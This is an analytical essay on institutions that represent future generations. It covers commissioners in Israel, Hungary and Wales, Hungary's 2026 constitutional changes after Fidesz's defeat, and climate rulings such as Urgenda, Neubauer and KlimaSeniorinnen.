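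| | Israel | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Shlomo Shoham, until 2006 | Sándor Fülöp, 2008 to 2011 |
| Remit | Twelve fields, from health to technology | Mainly the environment |
| Where the work came from | Bills and regulations before the Knesset | Mostly complaints from the public |
| Strongest power | Time to write an opinion, which could delay a bill | Suspension of administrative actions |
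| Use of that power | Rare and informal | None |
| What happened | Knesset left the post empty, then abolished it in 2010 | New constitution made the commissioner a deputy |

### Three problems of legitimacy

Smith identifies three difficulties for such offices. An unelected official constrains elected politicians, the people the official represents cannot defend the office, and nobody can be sure what those people will want.

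Smith answers the first complaint, the one Gafni made, with an argument from the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon that parliaments create independent bodies to correct known faults in the political system. These bodies are not guardians ruling above democracy, since a parliament can also take their powers away. This is a good answer in principle, but it would not have satisfied Gafni, who objected to having another unelected voice at all.

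In both countries, the commissioner hardly used the office's most provocative power. The power to delay or suspend decisions may therefore cause resentment without being of much use to a watchdog. Giving it up might help, but it does not guarantee survival, since the climate advisers in Britain and New Zealand cannot block anything and still face calls for their abolition.

Political vulnerability explains more of what happened. Smith quotes the policy scholar Jonathan Boston, who expects such an office to have few supporters and to antagonise everyone who benefits from existing policy. Most independent bodies have an organised group that wants them to exist, but the Israeli commission's supporters organised to defend it only in 2010, when it had been out of action for four years.

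Smith describes governments creating these offices and then abolishing them out of frustration. The dates suggest that leader turnover also played a part. Hungary created its commissioner before Fidesz came to power, and in an earlier report Smith blamed a change of administration for the loss of the Israeli one. Neither office was protected by its legal basis. The Knesset could ignore and then repeal the statute behind Israel's commission, and Fülöp lost his powers when Fidesz replaced Hungary's constitution.

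The third difficulty is partly philosophical. Decisions made now affect which people will be born as well as how they will live, so it is not obvious whose interests a commissioner represents. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Smith thinks it matters little in practice and that the real issue is whether one official should choose between competing visions of the future. Future people will disagree with one another as much as the living do, and a policy that raises their average welfare may leave some of them in misery.

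Shoham replied to his religious critics that he only wanted to leave later generations the widest possible range of choices. Smith finds this too abstract, because people who disagree about religion or the economy also disagree about which choices are worth preserving. Others have suggested replacing the single commissioner with several, perhaps separate ones for the near, medium and distant future. That would add only a few points of view, probably from people with similar social backgrounds.

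Hungary's design largely avoided this problem. Fülöp had a narrow subject, a constitutional right to rely on and a steady supply of complaints from which he could learn what worried people. But he lost his powers just as Shoham did, which suggests that doubts about who may speak for the future gave opponents a useful argument but were not the decisive cause of either loss.

### Would public participation have saved them?

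Smith proposes to remedy this by involving citizens in the regular work of the office. He favours deliberative mini-publics, groups of randomly chosen citizens who learn about a subject, question experts and discuss it with facilitators before making recommendations. Organisers use quotas so that the group resembles the population in age, education and other respects. Lobbyists find it difficult to influence randomly chosen members, who also have time to think about consequences that voters normally have no reason to study.

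A mini-public could advise a commissioner on which subjects to take up, or decide whether a complaint has merit. Officials could also agree beforehand how much weight to give its conclusions. Some Polish mayors have promised to carry out any recommendation that wins more than 80 per cent support in a citizens' assembly. They keep their discretion when support is between 50 and 80 per cent.

This would be most useful for working out what future people might want. A panel of religious and secular Israelis could have shown Shoham where they agreed, and would have made the charge of bias harder to defend. Its members would still be living people guessing about the unborn, but they would have more points of view than one judge can. Smith cites studies suggesting that such groups consider the long term better than ordinary political institutions do, though he acknowledges that more systematic research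 is needed.

Public participation would do less to protect the office. Few citizens serve on a mini-public, and the rest may not know that it exists. NICE, the British body that assesses medical treatments, had a standing Citizens Council, but the council had rather limited influence. Hungary's commissioner was closer to the public than Israel's but kept his powers for only one term. Smith responds that one term was too short to build a following. That is plausible, but a hostile majority may arrive before an office has had the years it needs.

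Legislators could also see a citizens' panel as a rival. Gafni complained that the people elect members of the Knesset to decide and that others keep getting in their way, so a panel that claims to represent the public might annoy him more than Shoham did. A panel also disbands when its work ends. Students, environmental groups and communities that have won a complaint have a continuing reason to defend a commissioner, so an office probably needs their support as well to survive. Smith hoped that the commissioner for Wales, who began work in 2016, would take participation further than either predecessor.

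### The officials Orbán protected

Fidesz weakened the official representing future generations but gave other officials much stronger protection. Over sixteen years, it filled the bodies meant to check the government with people it trusted and gave them long fixed terms. When the party lost the April 2026 election, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee counted 33 senior officials appointed during its rule. If they served out their terms, 32 would still be in office two years later and 16 after five years. Péter Polt, a former prosecutor general who had become president of the Constitutional Court, could have stayed until June 2037, when he would be 82.

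The party also protected its policies from later governments. About 35 subjects, including parts of family and tax policy, could be changed only through "cardinal laws", which need a two-thirds majority in parliament. A Budget Council with Fidesz appointees could veto the state budget, and the president, also chosen by Fidesz, could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March. A new government with an ordinary majority would have been unable to change much of what Fidesz had done, and might have lost office over a vetoed budget.

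Reformers recommend long terms and protection from dismissal for central bankers and future-generations commissioners too. The cases differ in who gets this protection and what powers they hold. Fülöp had a narrow mandate and asked questions on behalf of people who cannot vote. The Helsinki Committee describes Orbán's bodies as "independent on paper and captured in practice", and several of them could overrule or paralyse a government.

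Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority, so it could amend the constitution. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, describes the first two changes. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past service, which bars Orbán from returning. On 13 July it adopted the much longer seventeenth amendment.

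The seventeenth amendment ended the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok, who had been in office since 2024. It restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of the fifteen, including Polt. New rules let the judges choose their own president again and cut their terms from twelve years to nine. The amendment also moved subjects such as tax and public finance out of the cardinal laws and abolished the Budget Council's veto. From the next election, members of parliament may serve no more than twelve years in total, including past service, so 22 of Fidesz's 52 members will be unable to stand again.

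Some of the remaining officials left without an amendment to remove them. OSW's August 2026 review, *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, reports that Prosecutor General Gábor Bálint Nagy resigned after Magyar repeatedly called on him to go. Tisza nominated András Baka, a former head of the supreme court, for president. Orbán's government had cut short his term on the court in 2011, the year it adopted the constitution that demoted Fülöp's office.

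The two amendments do not appear to have restored that office. Neither OSW analysis mentions the ombudsman or the deputy for future generations among the changes, which concern the presidency, the courts, parliament and public finance. The deputy therefore probably still needs the general ombudsman's consent to act. The government plans to draft a new constitution, which would be the natural occasion to restore a separate commissioner.

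### Should a new government remove them?

Magyar's government argues that winning an election means little if the loser's appointees can still block the winner. It accuses Sulyok of failing to defend the constitution while Orbán was breaking it. About 70 per cent of Hungarians supported Sulyok's removal. Supporters of the amendment also point out that parts of it limit the new government. Judges gain influence over senior judicial appointments, and the Constitutional Court can again review tax and budget laws in full, a power that Fidesz had restricted in 2010.

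The Helsinki Committee, Human Rights Watch and the Rule of Law Clinic at Central European University support restoring the rule of law but object to the method. They say that a constitutional amendment written to remove one man undermines every fixed term, because any later government with two-thirds of the seats can do the same. They also say that if Sulyok had failed in his duties, the government should have used the existing procedures for holding him to account. Fidesz, which had used a two-thirds majority to rewrite the rules quickly, calls the amendment constitutional revenge.

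The arguments for changing the rules are stronger than those for removing Sulyok. A council that can block a budget and open the way to dissolving parliament gives a defeated party power over its successor that has little to do with long-term policy. Abolishing that veto fixes the problem for every future government, while ending Sulyok's term did nothing to improve the design of the presidency. Most people wanted him gone, but that does not settle the matter, because a fixed term exists to protect officials when the majority wants to dismiss them.

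However, the critics' alternative of waiting for terms to expire would have left many of Orbán's appointees in place throughout Magyar's first term. Ordinary procedures may also fail when the people who run them owe their posts to the same party. The Helsinki Committee proposes changing both the personnel and the appointment rules, so that no government can again fill these bodies with loyalists.

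Under Israel's 2001 law, a panel of three legislators and three academics shortlisted candidates for commissioner, and at least four of the six had to agree, so the politicians could not choose alone. A similar panel would make it harder for a ruling party to capture an office, but it would not stop a hostile parliament from leaving the post vacant, as the Knesset did. Preventing that would require another rule, such as one that keeps the old commissioner in office until a new one takes over.

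## Wales and the commissioners that remain

Wales, which has its own parliament within the United Kingdom, appointed Sophie Howe as its first Future Generations Commissioner in 2016. Unlike the first commissioners in Israel and Hungary, she had no power to delay decisions. She served one seven-year term, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. The office has worked under five first ministers.

### What the Act requires

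The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, passed under a Labour government, sets seven goals. Wales should become more prosperous, resilient, healthy, equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. Ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies must do as much as they can to advance these goals. They choose their own objectives and report on them. The government extended the duty to eight more bodies in 2024, bringing the total to 56.

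Public bodies must also meet present needs without compromising the ability of later generations to meet theirs. The Act lists five "ways of working" for doing this: thinking long term, preventing problems, checking how one objective affects others, collaborating, and involving the people a decision concerns. The commissioner advises and monitors public bodies, and the auditor general examines how they set and pursue their objectives.

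The commissioner's strongest power is to review a public body under section 20 of the Act. The body must take part, supply evidence and answer his recommendations, but it does not have to carry them out. British ministers have a similar duty to respond to the Climate Change Committee. Walker called section 20 "not a strong power" in evidence for *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Act after ten years by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. Other Welsh commissioners can do more, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, who sets legal standards and checks that public bodies meet them.

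Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, told the committee that the government had deliberately given citizens no legally enforceable rights under the Act. The legal scholar Caer Smyth thinks courts could still check whether a body took account of the five ways of working, but those duties cover only how a body makes decisions. Several organisations pointed out that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. The Welsh Act has no figure, like a carbon budget, that a judge could use to assess whether a decision makes Wales more resilient.

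### The M4 relief road

Supporters of the Act often credit it with the cancellation of a motorway. The Welsh Government planned a 14-mile, six-lane relief road across the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland, to take traffic off the M4 around Newport. Estimates at the time put the cost at about £1.4 billion, but it eventually passed £1.6 billion, according to Emily Price in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*.

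Howe objected at the public inquiry. She argued that ministers had misread the Act by accepting damage to nature in return for economic gains, and that it required them to pursue all seven goals together. She said better public transport would do that, unlike a motorway. The inspector, Bill Wadrup, disagreed, concluding that the road was in the public interest and that the environmental objections were overstated.

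Mark Drakeford, the first minister, cancelled the road in June 2019, after the government had spent more than £100 million on it. He said his cabinet would not commit the money, given the other demands on its budget. He also gave more weight than the inspector had to the damage to the Gwent Levels, which he considered irreversible, and said he would have refused the road because of it even if the money had been available.

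The Act cannot have decided the outcome by itself, because it already applied to the ministers who promoted the road and argued that the road complied. The change of first minister mattered more. Drakeford replaced Carwyn Jones, who supported the road, in December 2018, six months before the decision. The rising cost also gave any first minister a reason to cancel the road. The Act and Howe's objection probably made it easier for Drakeford to justify overruling an inspector, since he could cite a statutory duty as well as his own judgment. Walker's claim that the Act helped to protect the habitats is only slightly stronger. Howe herself told the committee that it is hard to show that the Act caused a particular decision.

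The cancellation has lasted. Labour and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, voted down a Conservative attempt to revive the road in 2025, and a Plaid minister ruled it out again in June 2026. But this is weak evidence of the Act's lasting influence, because the government can leave the road unbuilt without spending anything and would have to find the money again to revive it.

### The review after ten years

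The Senedd committee took evidence between May and December 2025 and found isolated examples of good practice but no change across the whole system. The auditor general had similarly thought that the Act was influencing long-term planning, but found that some public bodies gave it little or no explicit consideration.

Spending shows most clearly how little has changed. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, said an estimated half of Welsh Government spending had a negative effect on the climate and nature. Walker asked ministers to ring-fence spending on prevention, and the auditor general asked for looser ways to encourage it. The government rejected both. Hutt argued that prevention was hard to separate out as a budget line because it should influence every decision. The committee did not accept this argument, and called the failure to build prevention into decisions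 the Act's most pressing problem.

Smith had hoped the Welsh office would take public involvement further than its predecessors had, but this was among the weakest areas. Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University reported that public bodies had made only simple changes, or none, to how they involve people. The committee consulted nearly 350 citizens and found that few knew about the Act. In the commissioner's own stakeholder survey, 86 per cent of respondents had a positive impression of his office (Future Generations Cymru, *Cymru Can The Long View*, 2026). The office therefore has support among people who deal with it professionally, but has not built the wider public following that might defend it in a dispute.

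Witnesses disagreed about whether to give the Act more force. Critics complained of its "lack of teeth". The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a former counsel general and a member of the committee, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise". Health and environmental officials feared that stronger enforcement would replace cooperation with compliance. Two researchers cited the loss of Israel's commissioner as a warning against giving a commissioner too much power.

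The section 20 review power had been used too rarely to test either view properly. Howe used it twice in seven years, and Walker had not used it when the committee reported in March 2026. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, found it unclear whether the reviews had changed anything. Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act. That is plausible, but such successes leave little public evidence, as with Shoham's private negotiations in Israel.

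The reviews are also expensive for an office with about £1.6 million a year to oversee a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Howe's office could build up reserves to pay for them, but new accounting rules prevent Walker from holding any. Ministers, who are subject to review, therefore decide whether he can afford a review. The committee called this unacceptable. It asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges, and having the Senedd instead of ministers appoint and fund the commissioner.

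Walker announced a review of energy policy in July 2026, the first section 20 review since Howe left office. It will examine how ministers and public bodies can speed up the move to renewable energy and share more of the benefits with communities, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet*.

### Twenty-five bodies for the future

Other countries offer some evidence on whether more power would help. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies for public bodies that bring the interests of future generations into political decisions. He counted only bodies with people in post, regular access to government or parliament, and a remit wider than one policy area, which excludes climate committees. He found 25 in 17 countries, and 16 of the bodies still existed in 2022. He sorted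 them by how their members are chosen.

| Type | Members | Example | Found | Existing in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guardian | Experts, usually barred from holding political office at the same time | Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | 9 | 4 |
| Internal advisory or coordinating body | Members of parliament, ministers or officials | Committee for the Future, Finland | 6 | 4 |
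| Stakeholder council | Representatives of business, unions, campaign groups and others | Federal Council for Sustainable Development, Belgium | 10 | 8 |

Almost all of these bodies can advise, publicise and recommend. Only four had what Rose calls a hard power, one that forces politicians to respond visibly to the body. Hard powers include the power to delay a law or go to court, and a duty on government to justify in writing any departure from the body's advice. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that most dedicated institutions depend on advocacy, reporting and bringing people together.

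Rose also gave each body a combined score for its formal powers, access to different stages of policymaking and legal protection. The two highest-scoring bodies, in Israel and Hungary, and the four lowest-scoring ones were all gone by 2022. He suggests that politicians see strong guardians as rivals and weak ones as superfluous. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and one of the weak bodies was an earlier Welsh commissioner meant to serve only until the present office opened. The scores also measure powers on paper, which may differ from influence. Still, the pattern gives some support to the committee's cautious approach to new powers.

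The stakeholder councils have lasted best, although their powers are unremarkable. Rose thinks this may be because their members come from many parts of society. A government that closes Belgium's council has to explain itself to employers, unions and environmental groups at once, whereas a single commissioner has no members who would object. The Belgian council also has the useful power to make the government give reasons when it rejects a recommendation.

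The European Union has instead given responsibility for the subject to a member of its executive. In December 2024 Glenn Micallef became European commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign organisation, says intergenerational fairness is rising on the EU's agenda. Despite his title, Micallef is a politician in the body that proposes EU laws, not an independent guardian. He can raise long-term concerns while his colleagues are drafting a law, but he shares responsibility for what they decide, and a later Commission president could drop the portfolio.

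### A new party in government

In the Senedd election of May 2026, Plaid Cymru won 43 of the 96 seats, Reform UK 34 and Labour 9, according to Owens's *What Wales's new political landscape means for cycling*. Plaid's leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, became the first person from outside Labour to lead a Welsh government. Every earlier change of first minister since 2016 had been within Labour, the party that passed the Act.

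The office has continued under the new government. Walker's term runs until 2030, so he did not need to be reappointed, and the Act required the new ministers to set their own well-being objectives within six months. In *A Warning from the Future* (2026), Walker judged that some of the government's commitments reflected his recommendations. He also wants the Senedd to set up a Committee for the Future (Future Generations Cymru, *Wales must think 100 years ahead not 100 days*), like the one Finland's parliament has had since 1993. It would give some members of the Senedd a continuing reason to care about future generations, which the Israeli commissioner's poorly attended sub-committee never gave members of the Knesset.

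In November Walker asked ministers to pause approvals of new AI data centres until they issued national guidance on matters such as water and energy use. He cited a poll in which 66 per cent of people were concerned about the demands on natural resources. The government did not agree to a pause. It replied that it would publish an update on planning policy by the end of the year and that existing planning rules still applied, according to Stephen Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. Walker had drawn attention to the subject while decisions were still open, but developers could still seek approval.

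The result of Walker's campaign on pay is easier to measure. The number of public bodies under the Act accredited for paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum, rose from 12 to 19. LondonLovesBusiness' *Low-paid Welsh workers cannot afford to face the next economic shock* puts the total number of bodies under the Act at 55. Only two of the seven health boards are accredited. The Living Wage movement was pressing for the same thing, so Walker cannot take all the credit for the rise.

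A commissioner who cannot compel anyone can therefore still help people who already have some power and some wish to use it. Drakeford could justify cancelling a road, and a seaweed farm used the Act in a successful appeal against a short-term licence, according to Stephen Price in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*. Over ten years this help has changed some decisions and how officials discuss the long term, but it has not persuaded governments to move large sums towards prevention.

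The commissioner has also not yet worked under a hostile government. Plaid had sided with Labour over the M4, so the change of government in 2026 was a mild test. A harder one may come in 2030, when Walker's term ends and Wales holds its next Senedd election. Letting the Senedd make the appointment, as the committee suggests, would protect the post from a hostile minister but not from a hostile parliament, which was the problem in Israel.

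## Courts that enforce duties to future generations

The Welsh Act lacks a standard firm enough to test a government's decisions against, but judges in several countries have found one in treaties, constitutions and climate laws. Some judges have ordered governments to do more for people who will live with the results of those decisions.

Such a case starts from a legal text that places a duty on the state. The claimant needs standing, the legal right to bring the case, usually based on harm they have suffered or will suffer. The question must also be justiciable, meaning fit for a court to decide and not purely political. The judge then tests the government's plans against the duty and issues an order if they fall short. Claims have failed at each of these points.

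### Clauses about people not yet born

Fewer than ten national constitutions mentioned future generations before the late 1960s, but more than half did by 2021, according to research that Averchenkova and colleagues cite. The clauses differ greatly in legal force. The preamble to Kenya's constitution refers to sustaining the environment for future generations, which may influence how judges read the rest of the text but imposes no duty. The Dominican Republic's constitution requires the state to protect the environment for future generations, and Bolivia's gives people of present and future generations a right to a healthy environment.

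A clause protecting future generations is of little use if nobody can invoke it in time to prevent harm. Courts traditionally require claimants to show a loss or injury, but a harm that is decades away may not have injured anyone yet. Kenya's constitution removes this obstacle by letting anyone go to court when the right to a healthy environment is under threat, without having to prove loss or injury.

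The best-known early case came from the Philippines. In 1990 a group of children, acting through their parents, asked a court to cancel the country's logging licences, which covered about 3.9 million hectares when only some 850,000 hectares of old-growth forest remained. The trial judge dismissed the claim as a political question. The Supreme Court reversed him in *Minors Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), holding that the right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" was enforceable even though it appears among the constitution's general principles, and that the children could sue on behalf of unborn generations.

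The ruling is famous, but its practical effect was limited. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial, the claimants did not pursue it, and no judge cancelled a licence. The children could also have sued for themselves, so the case did not really test whether unborn people need someone to sue on their behalf.

### Urgenda against the Netherlands

In 2013 the Dutch environmental foundation Urgenda and 886 citizens sued the state for doing too little about climate change. Urgenda asked the court to order the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40 per cent, or at least 25 per cent, from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The Hague District Court ordered the 25 per cent cut in June 2015, and the Court of Appeal upheld the order in October 2018. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) made it final on 20 December 2019, a year before the deadline.

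Dutch judges may not strike down a statute for breaching the national constitution, but the constitution obliges them to apply binding treaties. The higher courts therefore relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the rights to life and to private and family life. States must take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk to these rights once they know about it. The Supreme Court held that this duty covers hazards that threaten a whole population and may only appear in the long term. Urgenda did not have to prove that climate change was dangerous, because the state agreed that it was.

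The state argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. The Supreme Court answered that under the UN climate convention each country is responsible for its own share, so no country can excuse itself by citing other countries' emissions.

Deciding how much the Netherlands had to cut was harder, because the human rights convention contains no percentages. The judges took their figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In a scenario for limiting warming to 2°C in its 2007 report, developed countries cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. Governments had repeatedly endorsed this range at the annual climate conferences. The European Court of Human Rights interprets the convention in light of such shared standards, which it calls "common ground", and the Dutch judges did the same.

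The state correctly objected that the IPCC's range applied to developed countries as a group, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But the climate treaties rest on the responsibility of individual states, the Netherlands had very high emissions per person, and the state had once read the range as applying to itself. Until 2011, its own target for 2020 was a 30 per cent cut.

This change of target was the weakest part of the state's defence. After 2011 ministers replaced the 30 per cent goal with a 20 per cent cut across the European Union, and said that the Netherlands would catch up after 2020. The judges replied that every delay uses up more of the total that the world can still emit, so later cuts have to be steeper, costlier and riskier. The state never explained how it would manage them. During the appeal it also had to admit that a straight line through its own targets for 2030 and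 2050 would have required a 28 per cent cut by 2020, and the judges held it to the path that those targets implied.

### Did the Netherlands comply?

The government appealed in September 2015 while also taking steps towards the target, according to Urgenda's account of the case. Several of the strongest measures came only after the second defeat. *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, a record of compliance by the intergovernmental democracy organisation International IDEA, lists them. Ministers ordered the Hemweg coal plant to close by the end of 2019 instead of in 2024, and parliament passed a law to end coal power. In March 2020 the government raised that year's budget for green energy subsidies from €2 billion to €4 billion, explicitly to help meet the court's target.

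Emissions in 2020 were about 25.5 per cent below their 1990 level, so the state narrowly complied. In late 2019 the official environmental assessment agency, PBL, had forecast a cut of 23 per cent, with a range of 19 to 26. That forecast predates the pandemic and the larger subsidy budget, but money for new wind and solar farms could not have cut emissions much within nine months. Policy therefore brought the country close to the target, and the lockdowns and a mild winter probably accounted for the remaining reduction.

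Emissions rose again after the lockdowns, and the cut slipped back below 25 per cent before high gas prices pushed emissions down in 2022. A 2021 law had limited the output of coal plants from 2022 to 2024, but the government lifted the limit in June 2022 when Russia reduced gas supplies to Europe. The order did not prevent this because it applied only to a single date, which had passed.

### Neubauer and the freedom of the young

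Since 1994, Article 20a of the German constitution has required the state to protect "the natural foundations of life", mindful of its responsibility towards future generations. Citizens cannot sue on this article alone, so the young people who challenged Germany's climate law had to show that the law infringed their own rights.

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required a 55 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 and left most of the path after 2030 for the government to decide in 2025. An official advisory council had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards if it was to do its share to hold warming to 1.75°C. In *Neubauer v. Germany*, published in April 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court calculated that the emissions the Act allowed until 2030 would leave less than 1 billion tonnes of that budget.

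Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, including travelling, heating a home and running a business. If Germany used up nearly all of its allowance by 2030, a later government would have to restrict these activities abruptly and severely. The judges reasoned that the 2019 Act made those restrictions close to unavoidable, so it already affected the freedom of people who would be in mid-life when they came. The claimants could therefore bring a legal complaint now about a harm that lay ten or more years ahead. The judges also relied on foreign precedent. *Litigating the Climate Emergency*, a book on climate cases and human rights, lists the Dutch Supreme Court's ruling among the key decisions they quoted.

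The claimants won only in part. The judges accepted that estimates of the remaining allowance are uncertain, and they did not find the 2030 target itself unconstitutional. They also gave no rights to people not yet born, to whom the state owes a general duty that no individual can enforce. They required parliament only to set out the path after 2030 in more detail by the end of 2022.

Parliament did more than the ruling required, and sooner. In June 2021, about two months after the ruling, it raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent, added a 2040 target of 88 per cent, and moved the net zero date from 2050 to 2045. The ruling explains the speed, but other pressures helped determine the targets. The European Union had just raised its own 2030 target, and a federal election was due that September, with the Greens doing well in the polls.

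Three years later the government loosened the part of the Act that had been hardest on ministers. The 2019 law gave each sector of the economy a yearly limit, and the ministry responsible for a sector that exceeded its limit had to produce an emergency programme within three months. Transport exceeded its limit repeatedly, and in April 2024 the transport minister, Volker Wissing, warned that compliance might mean banning cars at weekends. Since July 2024 savings in one sector can make up for excess in another, and the government has to act only if official projections show an overall excess in two consecutive years.

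The 2024 change did not openly defy the court, because it kept the national targets that the ruling concerned. But it removed the rule that held individual ministers responsible for specific failures. Campaigners have since filed new constitutional complaints. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026), a yearly survey from the London School of Economics, also reports new German suits to enforce earlier judgments, including one over the government's 2026 climate programme.

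The targets have lasted through two changes of chancellor. This is better evidence of the court's influence than the speed of the 2021 reform, because later governments had less reason to want the targets.

### Strasbourg, Seoul and Montana

In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*, a case brought by older Swiss women and their association of more than 2,000 members. They argued that heatwaves put them at particular risk and that their government was doing too little about climate change. The court rejected the women's individual complaints because none had shown a grave enough personal risk. It let the association bring the case, partly because climate change divides burdens between generations. On the same day it dismissed a case that young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other states, because they had not gone to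 the Portuguese courts first and the other states had no jurisdiction over them.

The judges found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life. It had missed its 2020 emissions target and had never calculated how much it could still emit. Setzer and Higham explain that states under the convention must now set a national carbon budget or an equivalent, with reduction targets consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

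Both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared in June 2024 that the country was already doing enough, and the government took much the same position that August. The judgment still stands, and a committee of European governments supervises compliance with it. In March 2025 the committee kept the case open and asked Switzerland for more evidence that its targets rest on a quantified budget. It can continue to request evidence, but it has no power to change Swiss law.

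In August 2024 the Constitutional Court of South Korea ruled on cases brought by children, young activists and others. South Korean law set an emissions target for 2030 and promised carbon neutrality by 2050, but gave no figures for the years between. The court left the 2030 target in place but held that the lack of targets after it failed to protect the public and shifted the burden to the future. It gave parliament until 28 February 2026 to fill the gap. In November 2025 the government announced a 2035 target of a 53 to 61 per cent cut from 2018 levels, which covers only part of the period. Setzer and Higham, writing in June 2026, count South Korea among the countries where a ruling prompted legislative reform, and also cite it as an example of how carrying out a judgment takes sustained political will that can't be taken for granted.

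In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people sued the US state of Montana under its constitution, which requires a "clean and healthful environment" for present and future generations. The legislature had forbidden officials to consider greenhouse gases in environmental reviews of projects such as mines and power plants. In December 2024 the state's Supreme Court struck down that ban and rejected the argument that Montana's emissions were too small to matter. The ruling allowed officials to consider emissions but did not require them to refuse any project. In 2025 the legislature passed new laws that limited the scope of these reviews.

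### Why Juliana failed

In 2015 twenty-one young Americans sued the federal government in *Juliana v. United States*. They argued that decades of support for fossil fuels had violated their constitutional rights to life and liberty, and asked for a national plan to phase out emissions. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was harming the plaintiffs and that government policy had contributed to it. But two of the three judges ordered the case dismissed, reasoning that a court cannot hear a claim it has no power to remedy, and that designing and supervising a national energy plan was a job for elected politicians. The case ended in March 2025, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it.

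The young Americans were no less affected than the young Germans, but their judges had less law to rely on. The US Constitution does not mention the environment, and no federal statute set a target for national emissions, so a judge would have had to invent both the duty and the target. The claimants also asked for more court supervision than the Dutch or German claimants received. The Dutch judges, for example, set the required result and let ministers decide how to achieve it.

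### The International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, issued an advisory opinion, at the General Assembly's request, on what states owe one another over climate change. It concluded that states have legal duties to cut emissions stringently, in line with science and fairness, and to regulate private companies. The opinion itself is not binding, but it describes duties that bind states.

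On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly welcomed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those against. The resolution asks the UN Secretary-General to report on ways to improve compliance, so the subject will return to the Assembly. The resolution does not penalise states that ignore the opinion.

Judges have responded faster than governments. *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court* (2026), a tracker run by the environmental law institute IGSD, lists decisions that cite this opinion or either of two others from international courts. In one of them, from January 2026, The Hague District Court found that the Netherlands was not making a fair contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that it had discriminated against the people of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island, by failing to prepare the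 island for a hotter climate. The court ordered the state to draw up an adaptation plan and carry it out by 2030. The government has appealed, as it did in 2015.

In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights cited the opinion in a case about Norwegian oil licences. It found that Norway had not broken the convention, but held that a state must assess the emissions from burning the fuel before approving extraction, even if it exports the fuel. Setzer and Higham caution that judges have so far cited the opinions mostly to support conclusions they could already reach under national or regional law.

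### What the rulings have changed

Claimants lose these cases more often than the famous victories suggest. Setzer and Higham count 49 challenges to a government's overall climate policy that have reached a country's highest court, of which 18 had outcomes that favour climate action. Claimants of all kinds do better in South and Southeast Asia, where many constitutions include environmental rights, and worse in North America, where standing rules are strict. Germany's highest courts have heard many climate cases and upheld relatively few, so *Neubauer* is not typical even there.

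Legislatures have often responded when claimants have won. Setzer and Higham's survey reports that rulings prompted reform in Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea. It also cites research finding that renewable energy companies' share prices rose and coal companies' fell after such wins, apparently because investors expected the rulings to affect policy.

The evidence on emissions is much thinner. Researchers would need to know what a government would have done without the ruling, and elections, fuel prices and European law were all changing at the same time. The Dutch case is the easiest to judge because the order set a target and a deadline, but the pandemic makes even that result hard to interpret. Some of the emissions may also have moved abroad. Dutch power plants are part of the European Union's carbon market, which sets a shared cap across countries, so closing one can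 free permits for a plant in another country. The market's rules cancel some unused permits, which limits this effect but does not rule it out.

Court victories can also be lost when leaders change. In 2007 the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had the power to regulate greenhouse gases. In 2009, under Barack Obama, the agency formally found that these gases endanger public health, and this finding became the legal basis for federal limits on car emissions. In February 2026, under Donald Trump, it withdrew the finding, claiming it had misread the 2007 judgment, and repealed the limits. States and cities have sued, so judges will decide whether a president can undo the policy this way.

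### Objections, and how the judges answer them

Critics doubt that judges know enough to set climate policy. A 25 per cent cut in emissions affects farming, jobs and energy bills, and a court sees only the evidence that the two parties choose to present. The Dutch judges replied that they had not made their own scientific judgment. They took a range that the state had once accepted, imposed the lowest figure in it, and gave the state the chance to show that a smaller cut would be safe. This is a good answer on the scale of the danger but a weaker one on the number itself, because using a scenario for a group of countries to set a minimum for one of them involves a view about fairness that the IPCC had not taken.

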